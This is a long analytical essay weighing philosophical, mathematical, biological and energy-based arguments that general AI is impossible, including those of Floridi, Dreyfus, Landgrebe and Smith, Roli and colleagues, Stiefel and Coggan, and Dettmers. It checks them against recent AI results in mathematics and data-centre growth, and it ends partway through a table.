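OpenAI had the proof on 18 October and the Lean version a day later, so the automatic check confirmed a proof that the model had already found. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the model reached the proof by trying out steps in Lean, the way AlphaZero tried out moves.

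A Lean check also doesn't establish that the code matches the written proof. OpenAI's models had earlier solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and a Lean version accompanied the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code and the paper did not match. Hansen believes that the code does contain a valid solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. Lean's kernel had checked only the proof in the code, so mathematicians had to work out whether it was the same as the one in the paper.

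### Practice environments and websites for agents

AI laboratories now try to provide something like AlphaZero's 44 million games for ordinary work. They use reinforcement learning, or training by trial, error and reward, which needs a practice environment with a starting situation, a set of possible actions, a task and an automatic check of the result. For programming, this can be a copy of a real software project with a known fault in it. The model edits the code, the computer runs the project's tests, and the model receives a reward if they pass. For work on the web, researchers have built WebArena, a realistic set of websites that they can reset after every attempt, so a model can place the same order a thousand times without buying anything.

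Office work has no constitutive rules, though, so the builders of such an environment must invent some. Their check covers only what they anticipated. It may confirm that a customer received a refund without detecting that the accompanying message was insulting. In Floridi's terms, this kind of practice falls between chess and football.

Companies are also altering the real web. In *Agentic AI Optimisation (AAIO)*, Floridi, Buttaboni and colleagues (2025) apply the idea of enveloping to websites used by AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A page may contain thousands of elements, most of them irrelevant to the task. Its owner can label the important ones in code so that an agent can tell a price from a delivery date. The owner can also add a file, llms.txt, that gives the site's main content as plain text. The Model Context Protocol, a standard way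 for models to find and operate outside tools, had more than 8 million downloads a week. Floridi and colleagues expect a virtuous cycle in which more agents lead to more suitable websites, which make agents more useful.

They call such redesign essential, but their evidence does not establish this, because they did not compare agents on the same sites before and after a redesign. The studies they cite indicate that cluttered pages and poor documentation hampered the models of 2023 and 2024. But some of the remedies address temporary weaknesses. The llms.txt file, for instance, was a response to models that could not process a whole website at once, and newer models can process far more text.

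A redesigned website is like the dishwasher's box, because it helps the machine only while the machine is inside it. A practice environment surrounds the model only during training. If the model then does well on websites that it has never seen and that nobody has adapted, the practice environment has taught it skills that work outside an envelope. Practice environments therefore support Floridi's argument only to the extent that the skills learned in them fail to carry over.

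### What enveloping leaves unexplained

Fixed rules did not make mathematics easy for AI. The rules of logic have not changed in recent years, yet language models used to be strangely bad at the subject, as Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. In August 2026 a version of OpenAI's model Astra solved ten open problems with about $2,000 worth of computing, but the company's researchers had also tried it on other major problems without success. The Navier–Stokes result a month later took a group of 10,000 agents, according to Quanta Magazine. Constitutive rules allow unlimited practice and reliable checking, but a system must still learn which of the countless legal steps are worth taking. The recent progress has been in learning to choose those steps.

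Not all the successes have depended on a machine to do the checking. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among a given number of points on a sheet of paper can be exactly one unit apart, and mathematicians checked the proof themselves. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, which mathematicians had considered far-fetched for such a problem. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who credits the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and a command of a vast range of techniques. OpenAI said the model was a general-purpose one that had not been trained specifically for mathematics.

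A year earlier, another of the company's experimental models had scored 35 out of 42 points on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reported that the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without Lean or any other tool, and that three former medallists graded them. A defender of Floridi could reply that such models may have practised on problems with automatic checks, which is quite possible, since OpenAI published little about the training. If so, the skill carried over to proofs that no program was checking, and AlphaProof's translation into Lean was still an envelope that later systems could do without.

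A different objection is that language models learned mostly from text that people wrote for other people, such as recipes, court judgments and quarrels about football. Developers do prepare the data to some extent, by filtering this text and paying people to write and grade further examples. Floridi could also answer that digitizing the text was itself a kind of enveloping, and he does count the growing share of information that is digital from the start. But that envelope would contain a large part of what people have ever written down, and a machine that could work well anywhere inside it would already be very general.

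Floridi's other reason for doubt is that AI has no understanding. In a 2025 interview in Public Seminar, he compares it to someone assembling a jigsaw puzzle from blank pieces, by shape alone, while onlookers see a picture emerge. He may be right, but in the same interview he uses the dishwasher to argue that very different processes can have the same result. If so, AI's lack of understanding is a poor guide to which results it can't achieve, and results are what matter for general AI. His examples from 2016 are also dated. He joked then that his robot vacuum cleaner would never book a holiday with his credit card. Robot vacuum cleaners still can't do this, but by 2025 he and his colleagues were describing software agents that look for flights and hotels and try to book them.

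Enveloping is also doubtful evidence of a limit. Suppose that markers for a warehouse floor cost $10,000, and that cameras and software good enough to replace them cost $200,000. A sensible company would buy the markers even if the cameras worked perfectly. Floridi nearly concedes this when he writes that more sophisticated machines need less enveloping, and that how far it can go depends on ingenuity, cost and customers' preferences rather than on mathematical proof. Critics of general AI need cases in which a machine fails without its envelope however much anyone spends. They could look for them in unprepared places, such as country roads for driverless cars and unfamiliar kitchens for household robots.

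### The laundry forecast

Floridi's 2019 argument included a prediction that can now be checked. Engineers at Carlos III University in Madrid had built TEO, a 1.8-metre humanoid robot that could iron a shirt if somebody first laid it on the board. One of the engineers expected robots like TEO in people's homes. Floridi strongly doubted this and thought people would more likely use box-like appliances such as Effie, which was meant to dry and iron clothes, and FoldiMate, which was meant to fold them.

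The company behind FoldiMate closed without bringing its product to market, and Effie does not seem to have reached the shops either. Floridi had acknowledged that such machines might be expensive or work imperfectly, and two failed start-ups are weak evidence against his general idea. Nor are they evidence in favour of humanoid robots, which remain far rarer in homes than washing machines.

However, FoldiMate's design suggests where enveloping stops being worthwhile. Folding was easy inside the machine, but the owner had to feed in the clothes one at a time. The owner therefore still did the difficult part, picking each shirt out of a tangled heap and finding its shoulders, which was much of the work of folding it. Loading a dishwasher, by contrast, is much quicker than washing the dishes by hand.

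## The case that open environments make general AI impossible

Enveloping may just be the cheapest way to use machines, but other critics believe it is the only way, because no machine could ever cope with an environment that nobody has prepared.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an early version of this argument. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, hired him as a consultant in 1964, and a year later he submitted a report called "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence". The leaders of RAND's AI project thought it was nonsense. According to *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (Fjelland, 2020), it became the most requested report in RAND's history once it was released. Dreyfus expanded it into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, in 1972.

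AI researchers of the time often used toy worlds. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, for example, could follow typed commands to stack blocks and answer questions about what it had done, but its whole world was a simulated table of blocks. Researchers hoped to enlarge such worlds, or join several together, until they covered everyday life. Dreyfus objected that everyday life is not a collection of small worlds, because almost anything a person knows may turn out to matter. Choosing a birthday present, for instance, can depend on prices, the child's age, what the parents will tolerate and what the child already has.

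He also argued that much human knowledge is tacit, meaning people use it without being able to state it, so programmers could never write it all down. Fjelland borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. A cyclist who starts to fall to the left regains balance by steering left, and for a given lean, the curvature of the turn needed is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and knowing it wouldn't make them ride better.

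Neural networks weakened this part of the objection because they learn from examples, so nobody has to state the rules. Fjelland grants that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, acquired tacit knowledge of the game. But he thinks Go belongs to an idealised world, and that computers cannot get beyond such worlds because they have no body, childhood or culture. He also argues that they cannot learn causes, because that requires acting on things to see what changes. He describes a network that told huskies from wolves with 90 per cent accuracy, but did so by detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. Finding the mistake requires an experiment, such as showing the network a wolf on grass.

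Some of Fjelland's evidence is out of date. He asked Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. It answered correctly and called the question dumb, but couldn't explain why. Mitsuku ran largely on handwritten rules, so its failure is weak evidence about systems that learn. Computers can also now do the kind of experiment that Fjelland thought they could not, at least in some settings. For example, a software agent can change one line of a program, run the tests and compare the results. *What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) reports that language models have improved at questions about familiar kinds of intervention, but are still unreliable on what would have happened if some past event had gone differently. Fjelland may be right that present systems understand causes poorly, but he needed to show that computers always will.

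### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023), think that Dreyfus was right, but they replace his philosophical reasons with mathematical ones, which they mean to cover every kind of AI software that anyone might invent. Their argument has five premises:

1. General AI requires technology with an intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
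2. The only way to build such technology is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, people need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.

They conclude that general AI is impossible and that machines will not even match crows. Landgrebe and Smith (2021) had earlier said the same about bees in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, which also explains what they mean by a complex system.

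A complex system can change its own set of possible states. Compare a pendulum, which needs only two numbers to describe it at any moment: its angle θ and its speed of rotation ω. With L as its length and g as the strength of gravity, the equations

dθ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −(g/L) sin θ

give the rate at which each number changes. Physicists call the set of all possible pairs (θ, ω) the pendulum's phase space, and it stays the same however long the pendulum swings. A child who learns to walk, swim or play tag gains new ways of behaving, which call for new variables. Equations written for a crawling baby have no term for the length of its stride.

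However, whether the variables are new depends on how the child is described. The particles in the child's body had positions and velocities before the first step and still have them afterwards, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that these particles obey the laws of physics. The change is in the much shorter description that is useful to a parent. Such a change is a serious problem for a modeller who has to choose one short description in advance, but less of a problem for a learner that can form new descriptions.

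Complex systems also depend on context. An animal species adapted to several habitats behaves differently in each, and one specialised in a single habitat dies elsewhere. By contrast, Landgrebe and Smith point out that the planets would go on moving as they do now if the solar system were some light-weeks closer to Alpha Centauri. Language depends on context too, since "It's cold in here" may be a complaint or a request to shut the window. But a program can take context as part of its input, as language models do with the earlier part of a conversation.

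### Non-ergodic processes

The property that matters most to Landgrebe and Smith's case against machine learning is non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if a long record of one run reveals the average over all the runs that could have occurred. For a quantity g that depends on the state xₜ at time t, this means that

(1/T) Σ g(xₜ) → E[g(x)] as T grows,

where the sum runs over the T moments observed. Throwing a die is ergodic: anyone who throws a fair die for long enough will get an average close to 3.5.

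Landgrebe and Smith's example of a non-ergodic system is a group of children in a school playground. Patterns emerge, but they can change at any time and for countless reasons, so watching the children will never reveal a law that governs their behavior. A sample of such a system's past behavior is therefore never representative of its future behavior, and a program trained on the sample will eventually fail. Landgrebe and Smith apply this to conversation and conclude that no machine can learn to converse properly from recordings of people talking.

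Non-ergodicity alone does not have this consequence. Suppose a man tosses a coin before every step to decide whether to move one pace left or right. The average of his past positions never settles down, so the process is not ergodic. Yet one equation describes it completely: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ± 1, each with probability ½. The best forecast of his next position is his present one, and the recency heuristic forecasts flu in the same way. Landgrebe and Smith need the much stronger claim that human behaviour has no lasting pattern a machine could learn, even in the way it changes. The playground does not support that claim, because most children go indoors when the bell rings, even though they start new games without warning.

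In 2021, Landgrebe and Smith said that building a machine that could respond spontaneously over a longer conversation, as people do, was an unreachable goal. ChatGPT came out in the same week as the first edition of their book, and chatbots trained on recorded language now routinely hold long, unscripted conversations. Landgrebe and Smith also correctly predicted that a trained model would fail in ways that people don't. Language models still sometimes cite court cases that do not exist, but these occasional failures don't show that machines cannot converse.

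### Copying a brain and matching what it does

William Rapaport, a computer scientist from Smith's university, goes through the argument premise by premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024). He is willing to grant that the brain is a complex system, but he denies that general AI requires emulating it.

Suppose a function f describes how a person responds to each situation in some task. In Rapaport's terms, a machine simulates the person if it computes f by any method, and emulates the person if it also goes through the same steps. General AI needs only simulation. It doesn't have to reproduce any particular person's f, because people vary, and a machine only has to fall within the human range. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who remarked that people can fly even though they still don't understand feathers. Similarly, AlphaZero became a superb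 chess player without a model of any chess player's brain.

This seems to be the weakest premise in the argument, and Landgrebe and Smith's own definition of general AI makes it weaker. The definition also admits any machine that copes with the problems of the human world about as well as people do, however it works. They have a better reply in the 2021 paper, which is that city streets, shopping malls and mountain valleys are full of complex systems too, so a machine that avoided modelling the brain would still have to deal with things that nobody can model exactly.

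Landgrebe and Smith write that inexact predictions are not good enough for a machine that replaces people at complex tasks in natural environments, and that self-driving cars need to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Rapaport answers that human drivers aren't that reliable either. He thinks self-driving cars should be judged by whether they have fewer serious accidents in total than human drivers, even if some of those accidents are of a new kind.

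Landgrebe and Smith also argue that approximations of a complex system must fail because their errors grow exponentially. If the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, for instance, an error of 0.1 degrees becomes 3.2 degrees after ten days. After one day, though, it is only 0.14 degrees, and a forecaster who takes new measurements every morning can keep using one-day forecasts. Animals also rely on frequent correction. A crow landing on a branch in the wind cannot work out where the branch will be in a minute, but it can correct its course as it approaches. Frequent correction helps less when the first mistake may be fatal, as with Gigerenzer's crocodile, but that is true for people too.

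Rapaport also argues that an incomplete model can be an advantage. He cites the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, who held that every model has to leave things out, because an agent that took everything into account would be too overwhelmed to act. If so, people rely on incomplete models too, and Landgrebe and Smith would have to explain why only people can manage with them.

### Two meanings of "cannot"

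Landgrebe and Smith compare general AI to a perpetual motion machine. Physicists reject perpetual motion because it would violate well-established laws, but general AI would not violate any known law. Landgrebe and Smith say general AI is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. If such a predictor existed, someone could use it to write a program that stops exactly when it is predicted to run forever, which is a contradiction.

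Rapaport objects that Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind. He distinguishes an "epistemic cannot", meaning that nobody now knows how to model complex systems, from a "logical cannot", meaning that no method could exist. In his view, they assert the second but offer evidence only for the first. They review the known types of mathematical model, find none adequate, and argue that a new type would require discoveries even more far-reaching than calculus. They add that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance would never come. But Rapaport notes that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus either, and even experts can misjudge what mathematics will achieve. He also found that a complex systems textbook cited by Landgrebe and Smith calls such systems algorithmic and rejects the idea that nobody will ever understand them.

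He thinks language models only appear to understand, and that Landgrebe and Smith may well have shown that neural networks trained on statistics are not enough by themselves. He would add other methods, such as programs that reason explicitly about common sense.

The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the book's core argument. According to its description, it extends the argument to large language models, adds a chapter on the limits of physics, and discusses practical skill, or knowing how to do something rather than knowing that something is true. The discussion of practical skill brings Landgrebe and Smith closer to Dreyfus. Their 2026 essay still relies on the lack of adequate equations for the brain. That argument doesn't answer Rapaport's objection that a machine might perform as well as a person without such equations.

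### Engine blocks and coconuts

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) reach the same conclusion through a different argument, from biology, in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*. They start from affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's word for the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to an agent, such as a step it can climb or a locked door that keeps it out. They argue that general intelligence depends on finding new affordances, as when someone stops a ceiling leak with a cork, a wax-soaked rag and some duct tape.

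Their main example is an engine block, which is made for a car but can also serve as a tractor chassis, a paperweight or a wine rack, with bottles in the cylinders. One can also crack a coconut on its corner. Roli and colleagues claim that nobody can list all such uses in advance, and that no use follows logically from another. For example, one can't deduce that an engine block opens coconuts from the fact that it holds down paper. They say an algorithm works only with the objects, properties and relations that its designers defined, explicitly or implicitly. It can combine these like Lego bricks, in vastly many ways, but it can't alter the bricks themselves, as a child with scissors and sticky tape can. They conclude that no algorithm can discover truly new uses, whereas organisms do so all the time.

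Each new use also makes others possible. Kauffman calls the possibilities that are one step away the "adjacent possible", and *Beyond networks, towards adaptive systems* (2024) explains that realizing one of them changes the set of possible states. For example, nobody listing the uses of a field in 1850 could have included a drive-in cinema.

A program doesn't need a complete list of uses, which nobody could write, if it has general knowledge from which it can work out uses as they become relevant. Roli and colleagues admit that a program could find the coconut trick from three facts: engine blocks have hard, sharp corners, breakable things break when they hit such corners, and coconuts are breakable. None of these facts is about using an engine block as a nutcracker. Roli and colleagues respond that a use which follows from what the program already contains isn't a real discovery. By that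 standard, a person who puts the same three facts together hasn't discovered anything either.

The comparison with Lego has a similar weakness. *A non-ergodic framework for understanding emergent capabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Kauffman's theory to language models, as a possible explanation of how they select among continuations of a text. Roli and colleagues could call anything a language model writes mere combination, because it draws on a fixed stock of text fragments, but by that standard every English novel is also mere combination, since it uses the same 26 letters and a few punctuation marks.

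### Whether learned representations are a fixed list

Roli and colleagues anticipate the objection that neural networks form categories that no programmer wrote down. They answer that people still implicitly fix the possibilities by choosing the algorithm, the training data and the measure of success.

This stretches the idea of a fixed list very far. A digital camera with a million pixels and 256 shades of grey can produce 256¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different pictures, a number fixed at the factory. Yet a camera made in 1995 can photograph a modern drone. Limits on the form of the input therefore don't limit the kinds of thing that can appear in it. Human eyes also have a limited number of light-sensitive cells, and people can still see things their ancestors never saw.

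Robotics researchers treat affordances as something to learn. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics*, a 2023 survey, explains that the same surroundings offer different actions to different bodies, so a robot must learn for itself what it can do with things and what will happen if it does. Roli and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. A robot that bumps into an engine block may discover that it is hard and sharp, but they see no way for it to know that this matters for opening a coconut, while the block's slight movement to the left does not. If success takes several such steps and the robot gets no sign of progress until the last one, it can succeed only by luck.

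This difficulty helps explain why learning by trial and error can take so long, but it doesn't make such learning impossible. AlphaZero also found out whether it had succeeded only at the end of each game, yet it learned to judge which earlier positions were promising. It needed 44 million practice games of chess to do so, and a robot cannot practice by breaking 44 million coconuts. A robot might need fewer attempts if it brought knowledge from elsewhere, such as text or simulation, but only tests on unfamiliar tasks can show how far that knowledge transfers.

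Mathematical discovery, one of the examples Roli and colleagues use to support their case, is now evidence against it. They hold that even mathematical discovery is not algorithmic, because it depends on sudden insights and changes of perspective. They describe a riddle in which the numbers make sense only to someone who stops doing algebra and counts the closed loops in the digits, two in an 8 and one in a 6. The AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture involved a similar change of perspective, since it applied algebraic number theory to a question about points on a sheet of paper. The disproof follows from the axioms, but so does every theorem that human mathematicians have discovered, so Roli and colleagues could not use that fact to distinguish it from human discoveries.

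### Whether a machine needs goals of its own

Roli and colleagues base their argument about uses on a claim about goals. An organism continually rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so some things are good or bad for it. They think this gives it goals, which make some features of the world matter more to it than others. In their view, nothing matters to an algorithm, because its actions do not arise from its own internal history. Commenters in *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, replied that a language model does have such a history, in the parameters it acquired during training and the text it has processed since.

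*Naturalizing relevance realization* (Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues, 2024) develops the point using Savage's distinction between small and large worlds. It argues that algorithms exist in small worlds, where somebody has already defined the problem, while organisms live in a large world and must first work out what is relevant to them. A porpoise and a paramecium may share the same water, but the porpoise glides through it while the single-celled paramecium has to drill through it as if it were thick syrup. Because relevance depends on the creature's goals, body and situation, which keep changing one another, Jaeger and colleagues hold that no formal system can capture it completely. The notes to Brain Inspired's interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026) describe the ability to judge which problem is worth solving as a fundamental difference between organisms and AI.

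Roli and colleagues may be right that programs have no purposes of their own. That matters less if general AI means performing well across a very wide range of tasks, since a person can supply the purpose. Accountants rarely choose which company's books to audit, but their work still takes intelligence. Roli and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion partly because they count setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence. They also accept that algorithms may achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without setting their own goals, and that people might one day build a full general intelligence out of living cells.

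An agent with an assigned goal must still decide what is relevant to it. For example, an agent repairing an unfamiliar program must choose which of thousands of files to read. Deciding what is relevant is the more important part of Jaeger's challenge, and machines have made progress on it. They have learned, for instance, which of the countless legal steps in a proof are worth trying.

Roli and colleagues compare the limit they describe with Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel proved that any consistent formal theory strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. Roli and colleagues acknowledge that such statements very rarely matter in mathematical practice, and that people can always extend a model to include a behaviour it missed. If the comparison holds, some organisms' behaviour will always lie outside a given program, but the program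 might still do nearly everything people ask of it.

### Conditions instead of a proof

Bakshi, a lawyer in New Delhi, takes a more cautious approach. He says explicitly that he is not arguing that general AI is impossible. He proposes 23 conditions that a general intelligence would have to meet, and examines six of them in detail:

- symbols with a real connection to the things they stand for;
- an understanding of cause and effect;
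- a body;
- participation in a culture that passes on knowledge;
- participation in institutions such as courts;
- an ability to deal with other agents' incentives and private information.

Several of these were on Dreyfus's list, but Bakshi's discussion of bodies accounts for newer machines. He accepts that robots now learn from real movements as well as from text. However, they usually learn their concepts from the Internet before they get a body, while children start with a body and learn concepts later. Experiments could show whether the order matters.

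Bakshi's central claim is that progress on one condition will not by itself produce progress on another, so no single advance can lead to general AI. He derives five predictions from this and states what would refute each. One is that better grounding of symbols will not lead to better causal reasoning. He would consider this refuted if scores on the two abilities had a rank correlation above 0.7 across at least ten families of leading models tested within the same year. The test is imperfect, because a company with more computing power may improve at both for unrelated reasons, and Bakshi warns that models with shared training data or ancestry can distort such comparisons. His predictions are still easier to assess than a claim about everything anyone might ever invent, because he states what would refute them.

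The predictions mostly test whether the conditions are independent of one another, not whether general intelligence requires them. Bakshi derives the conditions largely from human beings, the only example of general intelligence he recognises, and he concedes that the case for some of them, including a body, is weaker. If a machine with no body performed well across a very wide range of unfamiliar tasks, it would show that a body is a feature of human intelligence but not a requirement for general intelligence.

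## The case that energy, materials and the biosphere limit general AI

Dreyfus and his successors argue that AI is limited by what a machine can learn or represent. Other critics expect the limit to come from the electricity, chips and money that computers need, and from the stable society needed to supply them. These critics make three claims, each of which could be true without the others. Some say the laws of physics set a minimum amount of energy for computing. Others expect today's chips, power stations and budgets to halt progress long before computers get near that minimum. Still others hold that all technical progress depends on a healthy biosphere, which people are now damaging.

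### The minimum set by physics

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information has an unavoidable cost in energy. Imagine a memory cell that may hold either a 0 or a 1, and a computer that resets it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states have become one, so the cell's entropy has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat. At temperature T, the heat is at least

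E = kT ln 2.

At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (Djordjevic, 2026) uses this figure to compare how efficiently different learners acquire useful information.

Real computers use far more energy than this limit. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023) reports that the supercomputer Frontier, then the fastest in the world, did 1.685 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations a second on 21 million watts. That is about 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules per operation, or more than four billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. An operation on long numbers erases many bits, but even if each one erased several thousand, Frontier would still use roughly a million times the minimum energy.

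The Landauer limit also applies only to erasing information. A computer that never erased anything could in principle use even less energy, although Stiefel and Coggan doubt that such a machine could run fast enough to be useful. The brain obeys the same physics as a chip, so the limit cannot by itself rule out general intelligence in a machine.

### A brain and a data centre

The human brain uses about 20 watts, which *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence* puts at less than a millionth of the power of the largest supercomputer. A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes a data centre of about 1.1 gigawatts that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. It cost $35 billion and has computing power equivalent to roughly 700,000 Nvidia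 H100 chips.

Comparing a whole data centre with one brain makes AI look less energy-efficient than it is, because running one copy of a model doesn't take the whole data centre. New Carlisle has about 1,600 watts for each H100-equivalent chip. If a model ran on eight of these, it would draw about 13 kilowatts, as much as 630 brains, compared with 50 million for the whole data centre. It would also normally answer many people at once. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that a single chatbot query takes less energy than running a microwave oven for ten seconds.

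The 20-watt figure for the brain also excludes the energy used by the rest of the body, by the farming that feeds it and during the years of learning before a person can do skilled work. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. Training a large model takes far more energy than that, but people can copy the trained model repeatedly, while each child has to learn from scratch.

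A machine could also match a person's work without matching a brain's efficiency. If it needed 20 kilowatts, it would use a thousand times as much power as a 20-watt brain, but at ten cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity would cost two dollars an hour, which many employers would pay. Comparing power alone also leaves out differences in the work done. A model can translate hundreds of thousands of lines of code in the time a person needs to read them, while a brain can drive a car and remember an errand on the same 20 watts.

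### The energy estimate for superintelligence

Stiefel and Coggan use the brain's efficiency to argue against superintelligence, or AI much more intelligent than people. Their "Erasi equation" (from "energy requirement of artificial superintelligence") is

E(ASI) = E(brain) × f × G × s.

Here E(brain) is the power of one brain, which they put at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs than a brain for the same computation. G is the number of brains the machine must match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. They set G at 8 billion, because humanity solves its problems collectively, and s at 3, because a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. With f at 2.7 × 10¹³, the machine would need 7.8 × 10²⁴ watts, about 45 million times the power of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Surpassing a single brain by the same factor would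 take 9.7 × 10¹⁴ watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States in 2022.

The argument depends almost entirely on f. Stiefel and Coggan derived it from the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which simulated 10 million neurons of a mouse's cortex in fine biological detail. The computer drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second, so it ran about 30,000 times slower than real time. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons as the simulation, which raises the power to 2.7 gigawatts, and running in real time would take 30,000 times more than that. Dividing the result by 12 watts gives an f of about 7 × 10¹², a quarter of the published value, but a factor of four makes little difference at this scale.

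The choice of what to measure makes a much bigger difference. Simulating a device in detail can take far more energy than doing what the device does. If an engineer simulated a pocket calculator by computing the movement of every electron in its circuits, adding two and two would occupy a supercomputer for hours, but that wouldn't mean arithmetic needs megawatts.

Stiefel and Coggan anticipate this objection. They agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but they argue that it must perform the same amount of computation, because even a single neuron responds to its inputs in complex ways. They accept that leaving out biological detail might reduce the energy needed by a factor of 1,000, but say the remaining demand would still be impossible to meet. However, they assume without showing that general intelligence needs all this computation. Much of what happens in a neuron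 keeps the cell alive, and nobody knows how much of the rest a machine would have to match. Their assumption resembles Landgrebe and Smith's premise that general AI requires emulating the brain, and Rapaport's objection also applies, since a machine may produce the same results with less computation.

*A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence* (Stiefel and Coggan, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, shows how much the estimate depends on its inputs. It set G at 8 million, because it assumed that 1 per cent of people spend a tenth of their lives planning and coordinating society's work, and it took the simulation to be 300,000 times slower than real time. The result was 7.8 × 10²² watts, a hundredth of the later figure. Its most optimistic case, a single brain with the thousandfold saving, came to 10¹³ watts. The highest estimate across the two versions is nearly a trillion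 times the lowest, and all of them start from the Blue Brain simulation.

Stiefel and Coggan think superintelligence is unlikely on silicon chips but possible in principle, perhaps with computers made of large organic molecules. They reject Roli and colleagues' view that only organisms can have agency.

### Dettmers and Fu on the future of chips

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University known for methods that let AI models run on less memory, bases his case on the physical limits of computation rather than on simulated brains. His December 2025 essay, *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, starts with the movement of data. A chip has to bring two numbers together before it can combine them, and the farther they have to travel, the more time and energy this takes. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient, but they improve data movement less. As a result, memory now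 takes up almost all the area of a chip. Engineers could easily add far more arithmetic units, but the memory could not supply them with numbers fast enough to keep them busy.

Dettmers argues that GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and that gains since then have come from improvements engineers can make only once. One such improvement is storing numbers at lower precision. Using 8 bits per number instead of 16 halves the data to move, and using 4 halves it again, but a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so little remains to cut. He expected the gains from better arrangements of whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

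Dettmers's other premise is that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For example, each step up in a model's ability might require ten times as much computing. If chips also become ten times better between steps, each step takes about the same resources. If chips stop improving, the next three steps take 10, 100 and 1,000 times the resources of the starting point. Dettmers concluded that one or perhaps two years of scaling were left before further growth became physically infeasible.

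Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month in an essay, *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI, where Fu leads work on the software that runs directly on GPUs, summarised his main figures in *Research POV* (2025). Leading training runs often used only about 20 per cent of the arithmetic their chips could do, and models answering users often used less than 10 per cent. Fu also pointed out that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so nobody had yet seen what clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest chips could produce.

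Better use of existing chips would help only briefly. Raising utilisation from 20 to 100 per cent would multiply useful computing by five, but like the improvements on Dettmers's list, this could happen only once. If computing needs grew 2.5-fold each year, the gain would cover less than two years of growth. Dettmers's argument also suggests that so much capacity goes unused because chips cannot calculate while they wait for data. Fu's point about the delay between new chips and new models is stronger, because the results of a model trained on older chips cannot show the limits of newer ones.

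Dettmers and Fu met on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026) and agreed on much, including that AI agents are very useful. Fu said that agents could already help with GPU software, which he called the "final boss" of programming, and Dettmers advised people to use agents or be left behind.

Dettmers's hardware argument is not enough to establish the conclusion in his title. He also counts physical work as part of AGI, and argues that data from the physical world is too expensive for robots to learn most of this work. He adds that many of the remaining jobs are not worth automating. For example, unloading his dishwasher takes him two minutes. That is a reason not to buy a robot, but it hardly shows that nobody could build one. He also observes that two smaller Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, had matched the leading models without vast resources. If so, the amount of hardware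 is a poor predictor of a model's abilities, and AI could keep improving even if hardware growth stopped.

### Chips, power and money since then

Nearly a year later, data centre construction had not slowed in the way Dettmers expected. The largest site in August 2024 had the computing power of 80,000 H100s. By May 2026 the record was 760,000, and Epoch AI calculates that it had doubled every seven months. The record for power capacity doubled every ten months. Together, these trends imply that computing per watt rose by roughly 40 per cent a year.

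OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. The company has disclosed how much electrical power its computers need, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* converts this into computing capacity. The last column shows the ratio of the two.

| End of year | Power (gigawatts) | H100-equivalents | Watts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | 103,000 | 1,900 |
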